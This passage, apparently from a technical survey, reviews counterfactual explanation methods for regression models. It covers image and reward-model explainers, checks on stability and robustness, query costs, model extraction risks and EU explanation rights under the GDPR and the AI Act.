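*Counterfactual Explanation for Regression via Disentanglement in Latent Space* (Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2023) presents a method designed for regression from the start. An encoder network compresses an input into a short code, and a decoder network rebuilds the input from that code and the model's prediction. During training, a third network learns to estimate the prediction from the code, and the encoder is penalized when the estimates are accurate. This pushes information about the prediction out of the code, so the decoder has to get it from the prediction itself. A fourth network learns to tell rebuilt inputs from real ones, which pushes the decoder towards realistic results.

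In one test, a model estimated how far a handwritten digit was rotated, from 0 to 45 degrees. The code came to hold things like stroke thickness and writing style. To see what a digit at 10 degrees would look like at 45, the explainer keeps its code and gives the decoder a series of numbers between 10 and 45. The explainer queries the model on each resulting image and stops when the prediction is within a chosen tolerance of 45. (The printed algorithm compares each image with its own intermediate number, so anyone implementing it should also check the last image against the final target.)

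The method needs the training data and the ability to query the model, but not the model's gradients. Training takes one query per record, which is 20,000 queries for the digits. Because training uses the model's predictions and not the true outcomes, other records of the same kind could probably replace the training set. The building manager's 700 hourly readings may be too few to train four networks well.

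Zhao and colleagues asked for predictions 0.2 higher on a normalised scale. The table shows how often each method reached the target, in per cent.

| Data | Zhao and colleagues | Gradient search on a code | Prototypes (Alibi) | Reinforcement learning (Alibi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 90.3 | 84.2 | 75.3 | 65.3 |
| Car prices | 89.5 | 70.9 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| House prices | 91.2 | 71.2 | 67.5 | 85.3 |

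Alibi's methods accept only classifiers, so the researchers sorted the outputs into 20 classes for them, which may explain some of their misses. The gradient search did not need this step. The new method took 0.04 seconds per digit, compared with 1.8 to 7.3 for the others, not counting the time needed to train the networks.

Its counterfactuals changed more of the input than Alibi's did, but the exact amounts are doubtful. For car prices, the reported sum of absolute changes for the prototype method is 0.014, while the straight-line distance is 1.075. Both figures can't be right if they use the same scale, because the sum can never be smaller than the distance.

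We should expect broad changes because the decoder learns what inputs with a given prediction usually look like, rather than which features the model uses. If expensive flats in the records usually have a lift, a request for a predicted rent of 700 may return a flat with a lift even though the rent model ignores lifts. The counterfactual would be valid and realistic, but the owner could wrongly conclude that a lift raises the prediction. With a table of features, an explainer can catch this by removing the lift and querying the model again. An image has no separate entry for the lift, so the explainer would have to edit the picture.

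### Diffusion counterfactuals for faces

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (Ha and Bender, 2025) uses such models to explain a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. The user picks a target age, which Ha and Bender call a reference value, following Letzgus and colleagues. The search reduces the squared difference between the predicted and target ages until they are within 0.05 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, a tolerance similar to the network's usual error.

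The pixel-space version changes the photograph directly. Before each prediction, it adds noise to the image and uses a diffusion model to remove it, which also removes many of the invisible patterns that could distort the age model's prediction. At the end, it keeps only the areas that changed most and blends them into the original photo. The latent-space version compresses the face into one code for general appearance and another for fine detail. It changes only the first code, with a small penalty on the size of the change, and generates a new face from both.

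Both versions need the age model's gradients, which the software passes back through the image generator to the pixels or the code, so neither would work as published through a vendor's prediction interface. Someone with query access could try a search such as CMA-ES on the code, which is much smaller than the image, but Ha and Bender did not test this. Neither version needs the age model's training data. For the latent-space version, Ha and Bender used a generator that other researchers had trained on a separate collection of faces.

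They set a target of 80 for faces labelled young and 10 for faces labelled old.

| Measure | Pixel space | Latent space |
|---|---|---|
| Facial attributes changed, out of 40 | 2.68 | 3.61 |
| Faces still recognised as the same person | 93.1% | 80.1% |
| Difference from real photos (FID, lower is better) | 30.9 | 26.7 |
| Disagreement with a second age model | 0.260 | 0.184 |

The pixel-space version made sparser changes, mostly to skin texture, while the latent-space version produced more realistic faces by also changing their shape. In a simpler test on artificial images, where only the colour of a red square should have changed, the pixel-space version was better at both changing the square and leaving the background alone.

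The FID scores are much worse than the roughly 1.5 to 2 achieved by the classifier method that the pixel-space version adapts. Ha and Bender attribute the gap to the task, since a classifier's counterfactual only has to cross the boundary between young and old, while theirs had to reach a distant age.

The disagreement with the second age model is a bigger concern. It averages 0.18 to 0.26 of the age scale, several times the tolerance of 0.05, so many images that met the target for one model were far from it for the other. The counterfactuals are still valid because they explain only the first model, but part of each change probably reflects a quirk of that model rather than a visible sign of age.

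The latent-space version often added glasses to a young face to raise its predicted age. To test this quirk, Ha and Bender used an image editor to put glasses on people in a few photographs, and the predicted age rose by seven years on average and by eleven in one case. The test required only queries to the model, though the idea for it came from the gradient search.

Counterfactuals were also generated at several ages for one face with a predicted age of 20. By 40, the main change was an earring. By 60, the jaw and neck had changed and there was less hair, and by 80 the lips and eyebrows were thinner. Explanations of a young-or-old classifier would not have shown these differences between age ranges.

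### Rewriting answers for a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the reward, which is meant to reflect how much people would like the answer. Developers use these models to train language models to give better answers. A reward means less than a rent does, because developers usually train reward models on pairs of answers, using the formula

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B))).

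The probability that one answer is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and so do rewards of 102 and 101. A reward of 3 has no clear meaning by itself. Jiang and colleagues therefore explain why a reward model scores one answer higher than another.

The method uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to rewrite both answers along 15 attributes, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and clarity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in an answer, then rewrites the answer around them to make the preferred answer worse or the other one better. A rewrite is a counterfactual if it reverses the preference of the model being explained, and a semifactual if the preference stays the same. A semifactual supports a statement such as "even if the answer had been vaguer,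 the model would still have preferred it".

Scoring the two original answers and their 30 rewrites takes 32 queries. The method needs only a pair of answers and a capable language model, not gradients or training data.

In one example, a user asks about betting on dog fights, and the reward model prefers the one of two answers that avoids the question. The preference flips if the evasive answer starts discussing dog fights or becomes irrelevant. The other answer gets a higher reward if it argues against the betting. All of this is sensible, but the evasive answer also gets a higher reward when it becomes rude or includes false information. Adding details about how to spot a winning dog also raises the other answer's reward, and in one case flipped the preference.

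To follow up on the rudeness, Jiang and colleagues collected 110 replies such as "What do you mean?" and compared each with a version that contained "the hell". The three reward models in their main experiments, with 0.4 to 1.4 billion parameters, scored the rude version higher 51 to 75 per cent of the time. Two stronger models with 8 billion parameters did so 30 and 15 per cent of the time.

The main experiments used 150 comparisons from each of three human preference datasets. The method found counterfactuals for both answers in 80 per cent of comparisons about helpfulness, 69 per cent of those about harmlessness, and 33 per cent of those from HelpSteer2, which has much longer answers. Two other ways of generating rewrites never exceeded 26 per cent, but neither included an instruction to make answers better or worse. When only the preferred answer had to change, they did about as well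 as the method or better, presumably because almost any damage makes an answer worse.

The method detected a known difference between the models, which is better evidence that it works. Only one of the three had the harmlessness data in its training set, and on that dataset, its preferences were the most sensitive to rewrites that made the preferred answer more harmful.

Models can also prefer the same answer for different reasons. In another example, two models preferred an answer that withheld private information about a phone number. A less appropriate tone or less assertive wording was enough to flip one model's preference, but only the rewrites for sensitivity and informativeness flipped the other's.

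### What a two-way choice loses

Turning rewards into a preference converts the regression model into a classifier, with the other answer's reward as the cut-off. Suppose an answer has a reward of 3, and making it vaguer lowers the reward to 2. The vaguer version is a counterfactual if the competing answer has a reward of 2.5, because the preference flips, but a semifactual if the competing answer has a reward of 1, because the preference stays the same. The reward drops by one point in both cases, so how often preferences flip depends partly on how close the rewards in each pair were to begin with.

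The conversion also hides changes in the wrong direction. Making the evasive answer about dog fights rude raised its reward, so the preference did not flip and the rude version counts as a semifactual, just as a rewrite with no effect would. The researchers found the problem only by looking at the rewards, and they list it as a limitation of their categories.

An explainer can avoid both problems by reporting the difference in reward between each rewrite and its original. Both answer the same prompt, so the difference is meaningful even though a single reward is not. A drop from 3 to 2 means, under the reward model, the original has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred to the vaguer version. This also works when there is only one answer to explain.

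### Explaining the reward itself

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every possible answer of one token (a word or word fragment). This took about 128,000 to 256,000 queries per model. One model gave "felicity" 4.47 and "wonder" 4.09. Anyone who has the full list of scores can look up an answer with a requested reward instead of searching for one. The rankings differed greatly between models with similar training, so an explanation of one reward model may not hold for another. Scoring every answer of two tokens would take at least 16 billion queries per model.

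For longer answers, *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much an attribute changes the reward on average. It also uses GPT-4o to rewrite answers, and shows how the side effects of rewriting can mislead. One film review began with a vowel, was full of typos and had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. Comparing this rewrite with the original would wrongly suggest that the initial vowel had lowered the reward by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to restore the vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that the vowel made no difference.

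This correction works if the side effects are similar in both directions and affect the reward independently of the attribute. It requires only queries to the reward model, and rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about 60 dollars. Jiang and colleagues' method compares rewrites with original answers, so corrected typos could flip some preferences there too.

Reber and colleagues found much smaller effects of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggests, and argue that the supposed bias towards long answers may be mostly an artefact. However, in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models. Reber and colleagues distinguish their method from counterfactual explanations because it estimates an average effect, which does not explain why a particular answer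 got its reward.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, return to individual cases by training a language model to read two answers and describe, in its own words, what the reward model favours in the higher-scoring one. To test a description, they add the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one. The lower-scoring answer's reward should rise and the other's should fall, but the preference need not flip. Requiring both changes gives some protection against side effects of the rewriting, since a rewriter that always corrects typos would tend to raise both rewards.

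Fewer than half of the descriptions (38 to 48 per cent across three reward models) passed the test in both directions, compared with 35 to 38 per cent for GPT-4o and 19 to 23 per cent for the attributes of Jiang and colleagues. The comparison with Jiang and colleagues is probably unfair, because GPT-4o picked three attributes for each pair, whereas their original method tries all 15 on the reward model.

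None of these methods lets the user request a particular score for a long text. *Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos et al., 2026) does this for student writing, which teachers grade in steps on a rubric. A language model chooses each word by combining random noise with its scores for the possible words. The method finds noise that would have led the model to write the student's text. It then prompts the model for a version with a different grade and reuses the noise, which keeps much of the wording the same.

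The requested grades agreed moderately with an automatic scorer's grades, at 0.67 for summaries and 0.40 for essays, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best competing methods reached about 0.33 on each.

McNichols and colleagues want to show students a better version of their own work, so they trained the language model on grades from human experts. To explain an automatic scorer, one could train the language model on the scorer's grades instead, much as Zhao and colleagues train on a model's predictions, and discard any rewrite that does not get the requested grade.

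## Checking the explanation and counting its cost

A candidate explanation found by search may still mislead the person who acts on it. The table lists the checks in order, with rough query counts for a model with 20 features.

| Check | Sign of failure | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Query the proposed input again | The prediction misses the target set | 1 |
| Query around it | Some nearby inputs miss the target set | about 60 |
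| Query along the path and beyond | The prediction turns back before or after the target | about 20 |
| Compare it with records and known rules | It breaks a rule or lies unusually far from every record | 0 |
| Try a retrained or equally good model | The other model misses the target set | 1 per model |
| Ask what the change would do in the world | Nobody can say why the real outcome would follow | 0 |

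The first query should use the figures as the owner will read them, because rounding can make a counterfactual miss its target. The nearest larger flat with a predicted rent of 700 has 58.333 m². Rounding down to 58.3 m² lowers the rent model's prediction to 699.60, which misses a target of at least 700, while rounding up to 58.4 m² gives 700.80. The same query also reveals a surrogate's mistakes and categories that the search treated as ordinary numbers.

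### Small differences and further changes

People read more into a counterfactual than it states. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, give the example of a 32-year-old with an income of 50,000 dollars and a bank balance of 4,000, who is refused a loan. The bank suggests a balance of 14,000. She plans to earn 5,000 dollars more a year and save it for two years. By then she will be 34 with a higher income, so she relies on the model to accept an input that differs from the counterfactual. She also assumes that a balance of 16,000 would work as well as 14,000.

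Günther and colleagues turn these assumptions into conditions. A counterfactual is stable if every input in some box around it meets the target, where the box leaves room on both sides of every feature. It is monotone in a feature if raising that feature further never makes the prediction miss the target. It is stable around the input if the same change would also work for similar cases. They prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative about how the model behaves, even if it is monotone. Either kind of stability is enough to make it informative, though the box may be too small to be useful.

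The nearest counterfactual is therefore never stable when features vary continuously. Any box around it contains inputs closer to the case, and all of those miss the target. A stable counterfactual has to overshoot the target. Suppose the owner wants to allow for a flat up to 1 m² smaller and 0.2 km farther out than planned. Together these changes would lower the rent by 22, so the search should aim for 722, which requires 60.2 m² instead of 58.4 m².

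That calculation requires knowing the slopes. With 20 features, a box has over a million corners, so someone with only query access has to sample it. If 59 random inputs from the box all meet the target, they can be 95 per cent confident that less than 5 per cent of the box fails. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes 299 inputs, all of which must meet the target. Even then, the result is weaker than the formal condition, which allows no failures.

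A provider who can read the model can improve on this by attaching an "explanation card" to each counterfactual, as Günther and colleagues propose. They wrote one for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advising an applicant to open a savings account and raise the savings to 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, the advice also holds for any larger amount, provided the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might reverse the decision. The researchers leave it to future user studies to test whether such cards reduce misreadings.

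For the path, the explainer can query ten evenly spaced inputs between the case and the counterfactual, and ten more beyond it. If one of the earlier inputs already meets the target, the search went too far and the explainer has found a nearer counterfactual. If the prediction falls back beyond the target, the explanation needs an upper limit. The taxi model that predicted a longer journey for a shorter trip is a reminder that common sense about direction can fail. (Going further is only supposed to help with a one-sided target. If the owner asked for exactly 700, a larger flat will overshoot.)

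### Plausibility without the training data

*Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kinjo, 2025) measures plausibility much as MOC does, by the distance to the nearest record. The month of hourly records can replace the training data here too, but the building manager needs something to compare the distance with. One option is to measure the distance from each record to its nearest neighbour, and to treat a counterfactual as unusual if its distance to the nearest record is greater than 95 per cent of those distances. Each record's neighbour should come from a different day, because the readings at 3 p.m. and 4 p.m. are often nearly identical and would make the test too strict.

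An unusual input may still be possible, so rules like GeCo's are better for excluding inputs that cannot occur, such as bright sunlight at midnight. Someone with no records can use such rules, published ranges and the judgement of people who know the subject. They could also ask the provider for just the distance to the nearest training record, which would reveal much less than the data.

### Trying another model

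Kinjo lists four ways in which a counterfactual can lack robustness. The provider may retrain the model, an equally accurate model may give a different answer, the person may carry out the change imprecisely, or a very similar person may receive quite different advice. In Kinjo's example of the second problem, a loan applicant needs 5,000 pounds more income under one model and 15,000 more under another that is just as accurate, so the advice depends on which model the lender chose.

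Only the vendor can retrain its model. After an announced update, the building manager can run two queries to check whether the case still gets its old prediction and whether the counterfactual still meets the target. Before an update, the manager can fit a few models to the month of inputs and meter readings, then check whether they respond to the proposed change in the same way. If they don't, the change may depend on a quirk of the vendor's model, as with the age estimates.

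Kinjo's method builds this comparison into the search. It trains several kinds of regression model, keeps the most accurate ones, and runs an evolutionary search that tries to improve all their predictions at once. Like MOC, it returns the candidates that no other candidate dominates. The best input for one model stays in the set even if another model predicts a worse outcome there than for the original case, so Kinjo is wrong to argue that the method ensures no model's prediction gets worse. Users should remove such candidates themselves.

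### Moving the prediction or the outcome

A change that raises the predicted rent may not raise the rent a tenant actually pays. To test how often this happens, Kinjo generated 1,000 records from a known formula, so that the true outcome of every counterfactual could be calculated. The searches looked for the changes that would raise the prediction most within a limited distance. The last column shows how many of the resulting counterfactuals improved the true outcome.

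| Model | Mean squared error | True outcome improved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 1.29 | 100% |
| Neural network | 1.26 | 100% |
| Boosted trees | 1.26 | 76.5% |
| Random forest | 1.30 | 70.5% |
| Combination of all four | 1.40 | 2% |

The first four models were about equally accurate, yet more than a fifth of the counterfactuals from the tree models would not have helped. This is probably partly because Kinjo searched with a gradient optimiser even on the trees. The search also went wrong on the combined model, where the counterfactuals were on average 4.8 units from the case, although the limit was 3.

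Kinjo's own method, using the best three models, scored 100 per cent on this formula. On a second formula with jumps, it scored 80, 96 and 98 per cent in three comparisons that apparently used the same settings, so a single figure from this experiment deserves some caution.

With real data, nobody has the formula, and no number of queries to the model can replace it. An applicant who borrows 10,000 dollars from a relative and deposits it changes the model's input but is no better able to repay a loan. Only an experiment or knowledge of the causes can show what a change would do. The explainer can report to the owner that the model would have predicted 700 for a larger flat, but should not promise that the flat would let for 700.

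### When the search finds nothing

A counterfactual may exist even if a search fails to find one. Spooner and colleagues prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. A proposed counterfactual is easy to check, but no known method always finds one quickly. Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. A model with yes/no inputs can represent such a formula by giving 1 when the inputs make it true and 0 otherwise, so a method that could always tell whether some input gives 1 would also solve the logic problem.

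Finding even an approximate answer can also be hard. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) study the objective of Wachter and colleagues for regression models with yes/no inputs. They show that no fast method can guarantee an objective value within even an exponentially large factor of the best one, assuming P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved quickly. The result covers neural networks with a single hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models.

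These statements describe the worst case. Artelt and colleagues acknowledge that practical searches often find useful explanations, and they leave the question of continuous features largely open. They also list models for which the nearest counterfactual is easy to compute, including single decision trees.

A search that can only query the model may miss a counterfactual that exists. Twenty yes/no features allow 1,048,576 inputs, and a model could predict 600 for all but one of them. A search with 3,500 queries would cover about 0.3 per cent of the inputs and would almost certainly miss the exception. Few real models behave like this, but someone with only query access can't rule it out. When a search fails, the explainer should therefore report that it found no suitable flat, and give the ranges it covered and the number of queries.

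Knowing how the model behaves can sometimes settle whether a target is reachable. Suppose the explainer knows that the predicted rent never falls as area increases and never rises as distance increases, and the owner would accept an area of at most 80 m² and a distance of at least 1 km. One query at 80 m² and 1 km returns 1,110. No allowed flat can have a higher predicted rent, so a target of 1,200 is impossible.

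### What the queries cost

The next table compares searches on a model with 20 numeric features. The figures are for one case, 700 available records, and 100 iterations for the methods that estimate slopes. The hypothetical vendor charges one cent per query and allows 60 queries a minute.

| Method | Calculation | Queries | Fee | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | averages in its tests on classifiers | 54–78 | under €1 | about 1 minute |
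| NICE | 700 records + up to 210 candidates | 910 | €9 | 15 minutes |
| Kinjo's search settings, one model | 50 candidates × 30 generations | 1,500 | €15 | 25 minutes |
| Finite differences | 21 × 100 | 2,100 | €21 | 35 minutes |
| MOC | 20 + 20 × 175 | 3,520 | €35 | 1 hour |
| Random directions, as in MACEM | 51 × 100 | 5,100 | €51 | 1.4 hours |
| Likelihood compensation, later version | 201 × 100 | 20,100 | €201 | 5.6 hours |
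| Likelihood compensation, original | 1,000 × 100 | 100,000 | €1,000 | 28 hours |

The methods differ in the questions they answer and in the quality of their answers, so the one that uses the fewest queries is not necessarily the best choice. The checks that use queries add about 80 to each method's total, which is small compared with most of these searches but more than ACE's entire search uses.

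The ranking changes if the vendor limits requests rather than inputs and accepts many inputs per request. Finite differences and evolutionary methods can send a whole round of inputs in one request, so MOC would need 176 requests. Bayesian methods such as ACE usually have to wait for each prediction before choosing the next input.

Rounding affects the final check as well as the search. If the interface rounds to the nearest 20, a returned rent of 700 could mean an unrounded rent anywhere from 690 to 710. A flat of 57.6 m² would pass, although its unrounded rent is only 691.20. This does not matter if everyone uses the rounded figure. If a later decision uses the unrounded one, the explainer should require a returned value of 720.

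A vendor may also update the model without telling anyone. Suppose an update adds 15 to every predicted rent just after the search has queried the original flat. The next query, at 51 m², returns 627 instead of 612, and the estimated slope becomes 27 per square metre instead of 12. To detect such changes, the explainer can query 20 fixed inputs before and after the search, which takes 40 queries in total. If any prediction has changed by more than the model's usual noise, the explainer should start again.

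### The provider's side

Providers have reason to restrict queries because exact predictions can reveal the model. A linear model with 20 features has 21 unknown numbers, one weight per feature and a constant, so 21 suitable queries determine all of them if the interface returns exact predictions. A label such as "approve" or "reject" reveals much less per query. A legitimate explainer could also use those 21 predictions to answer every later question about the linear model.

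Counterfactuals also reveal information about the model. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, show that published counterfactuals make a classifier easier to copy, because they help to show where its decisions change. On three datasets, copies that used counterfactuals agreed with the original more often than copies based on many more ordinary predictions. Offering several different counterfactuals per case improved the copies further, so variety that is useful to customers can also help a competitor copy the model. The advantage of using counterfactuals may be smaller for regression models, whose ordinary predictions already reveal more than labels do.

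Aïvodji and colleagues mention that some defences work by detecting suspicious query patterns. Someone explaining a single prediction may send thousands of nearly identical inputs, which could look like an attempt to copy the model, so it makes sense to agree on the search with the provider beforehand.

### What the law asks

European Union law gives some people a right to an explanation, but neither the data-protection rules nor the AI Act requires a counterfactual. Both concern decisions about people, so they would not normally cover a model that predicts a building's electricity use.

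Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The person concerned can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" and information about the expected consequences.

The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The information the assessment company later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought the company should disclose, among other things, its mathematical formula.

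The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would satisfy this right, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. That is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court of Justice presented it only as one acceptable possibility.

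A company still takes a risk if it sends only a counterfactual, because a counterfactual names only the features it changes. The judgment also requires that people be able to understand which of their personal data the company used. The words "actually applied" also seem to count against an explanation of a surrogate model that nobody has checked against the real one.

The company had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, but under the judgment courts can no longer apply such a rule to these requests.

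Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to explanation for people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring. According to Günther and colleagues, people can request clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The organisation that uses the system must give the explanation, so a bank that can only query a vendor's model would still have to explain its decisions. Article 13 should help the bank, because it obliges the vendor to supply the information needed to interpret the output.

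Articles 13 and 86 have different start dates. For the group of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules, including Article 13, to 2 December 2027. It did not amend Article 86 and kept the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, so Article 86 appears to have applied since then. In *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the law firm Steptoe also reads the amendment as leaving the dates of all other duties unchanged.

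Article 86 may still have little practical effect before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them don't start until then. For most systems already on the market by that date, the amended Act applies to their operators only if the design later changes significantly.
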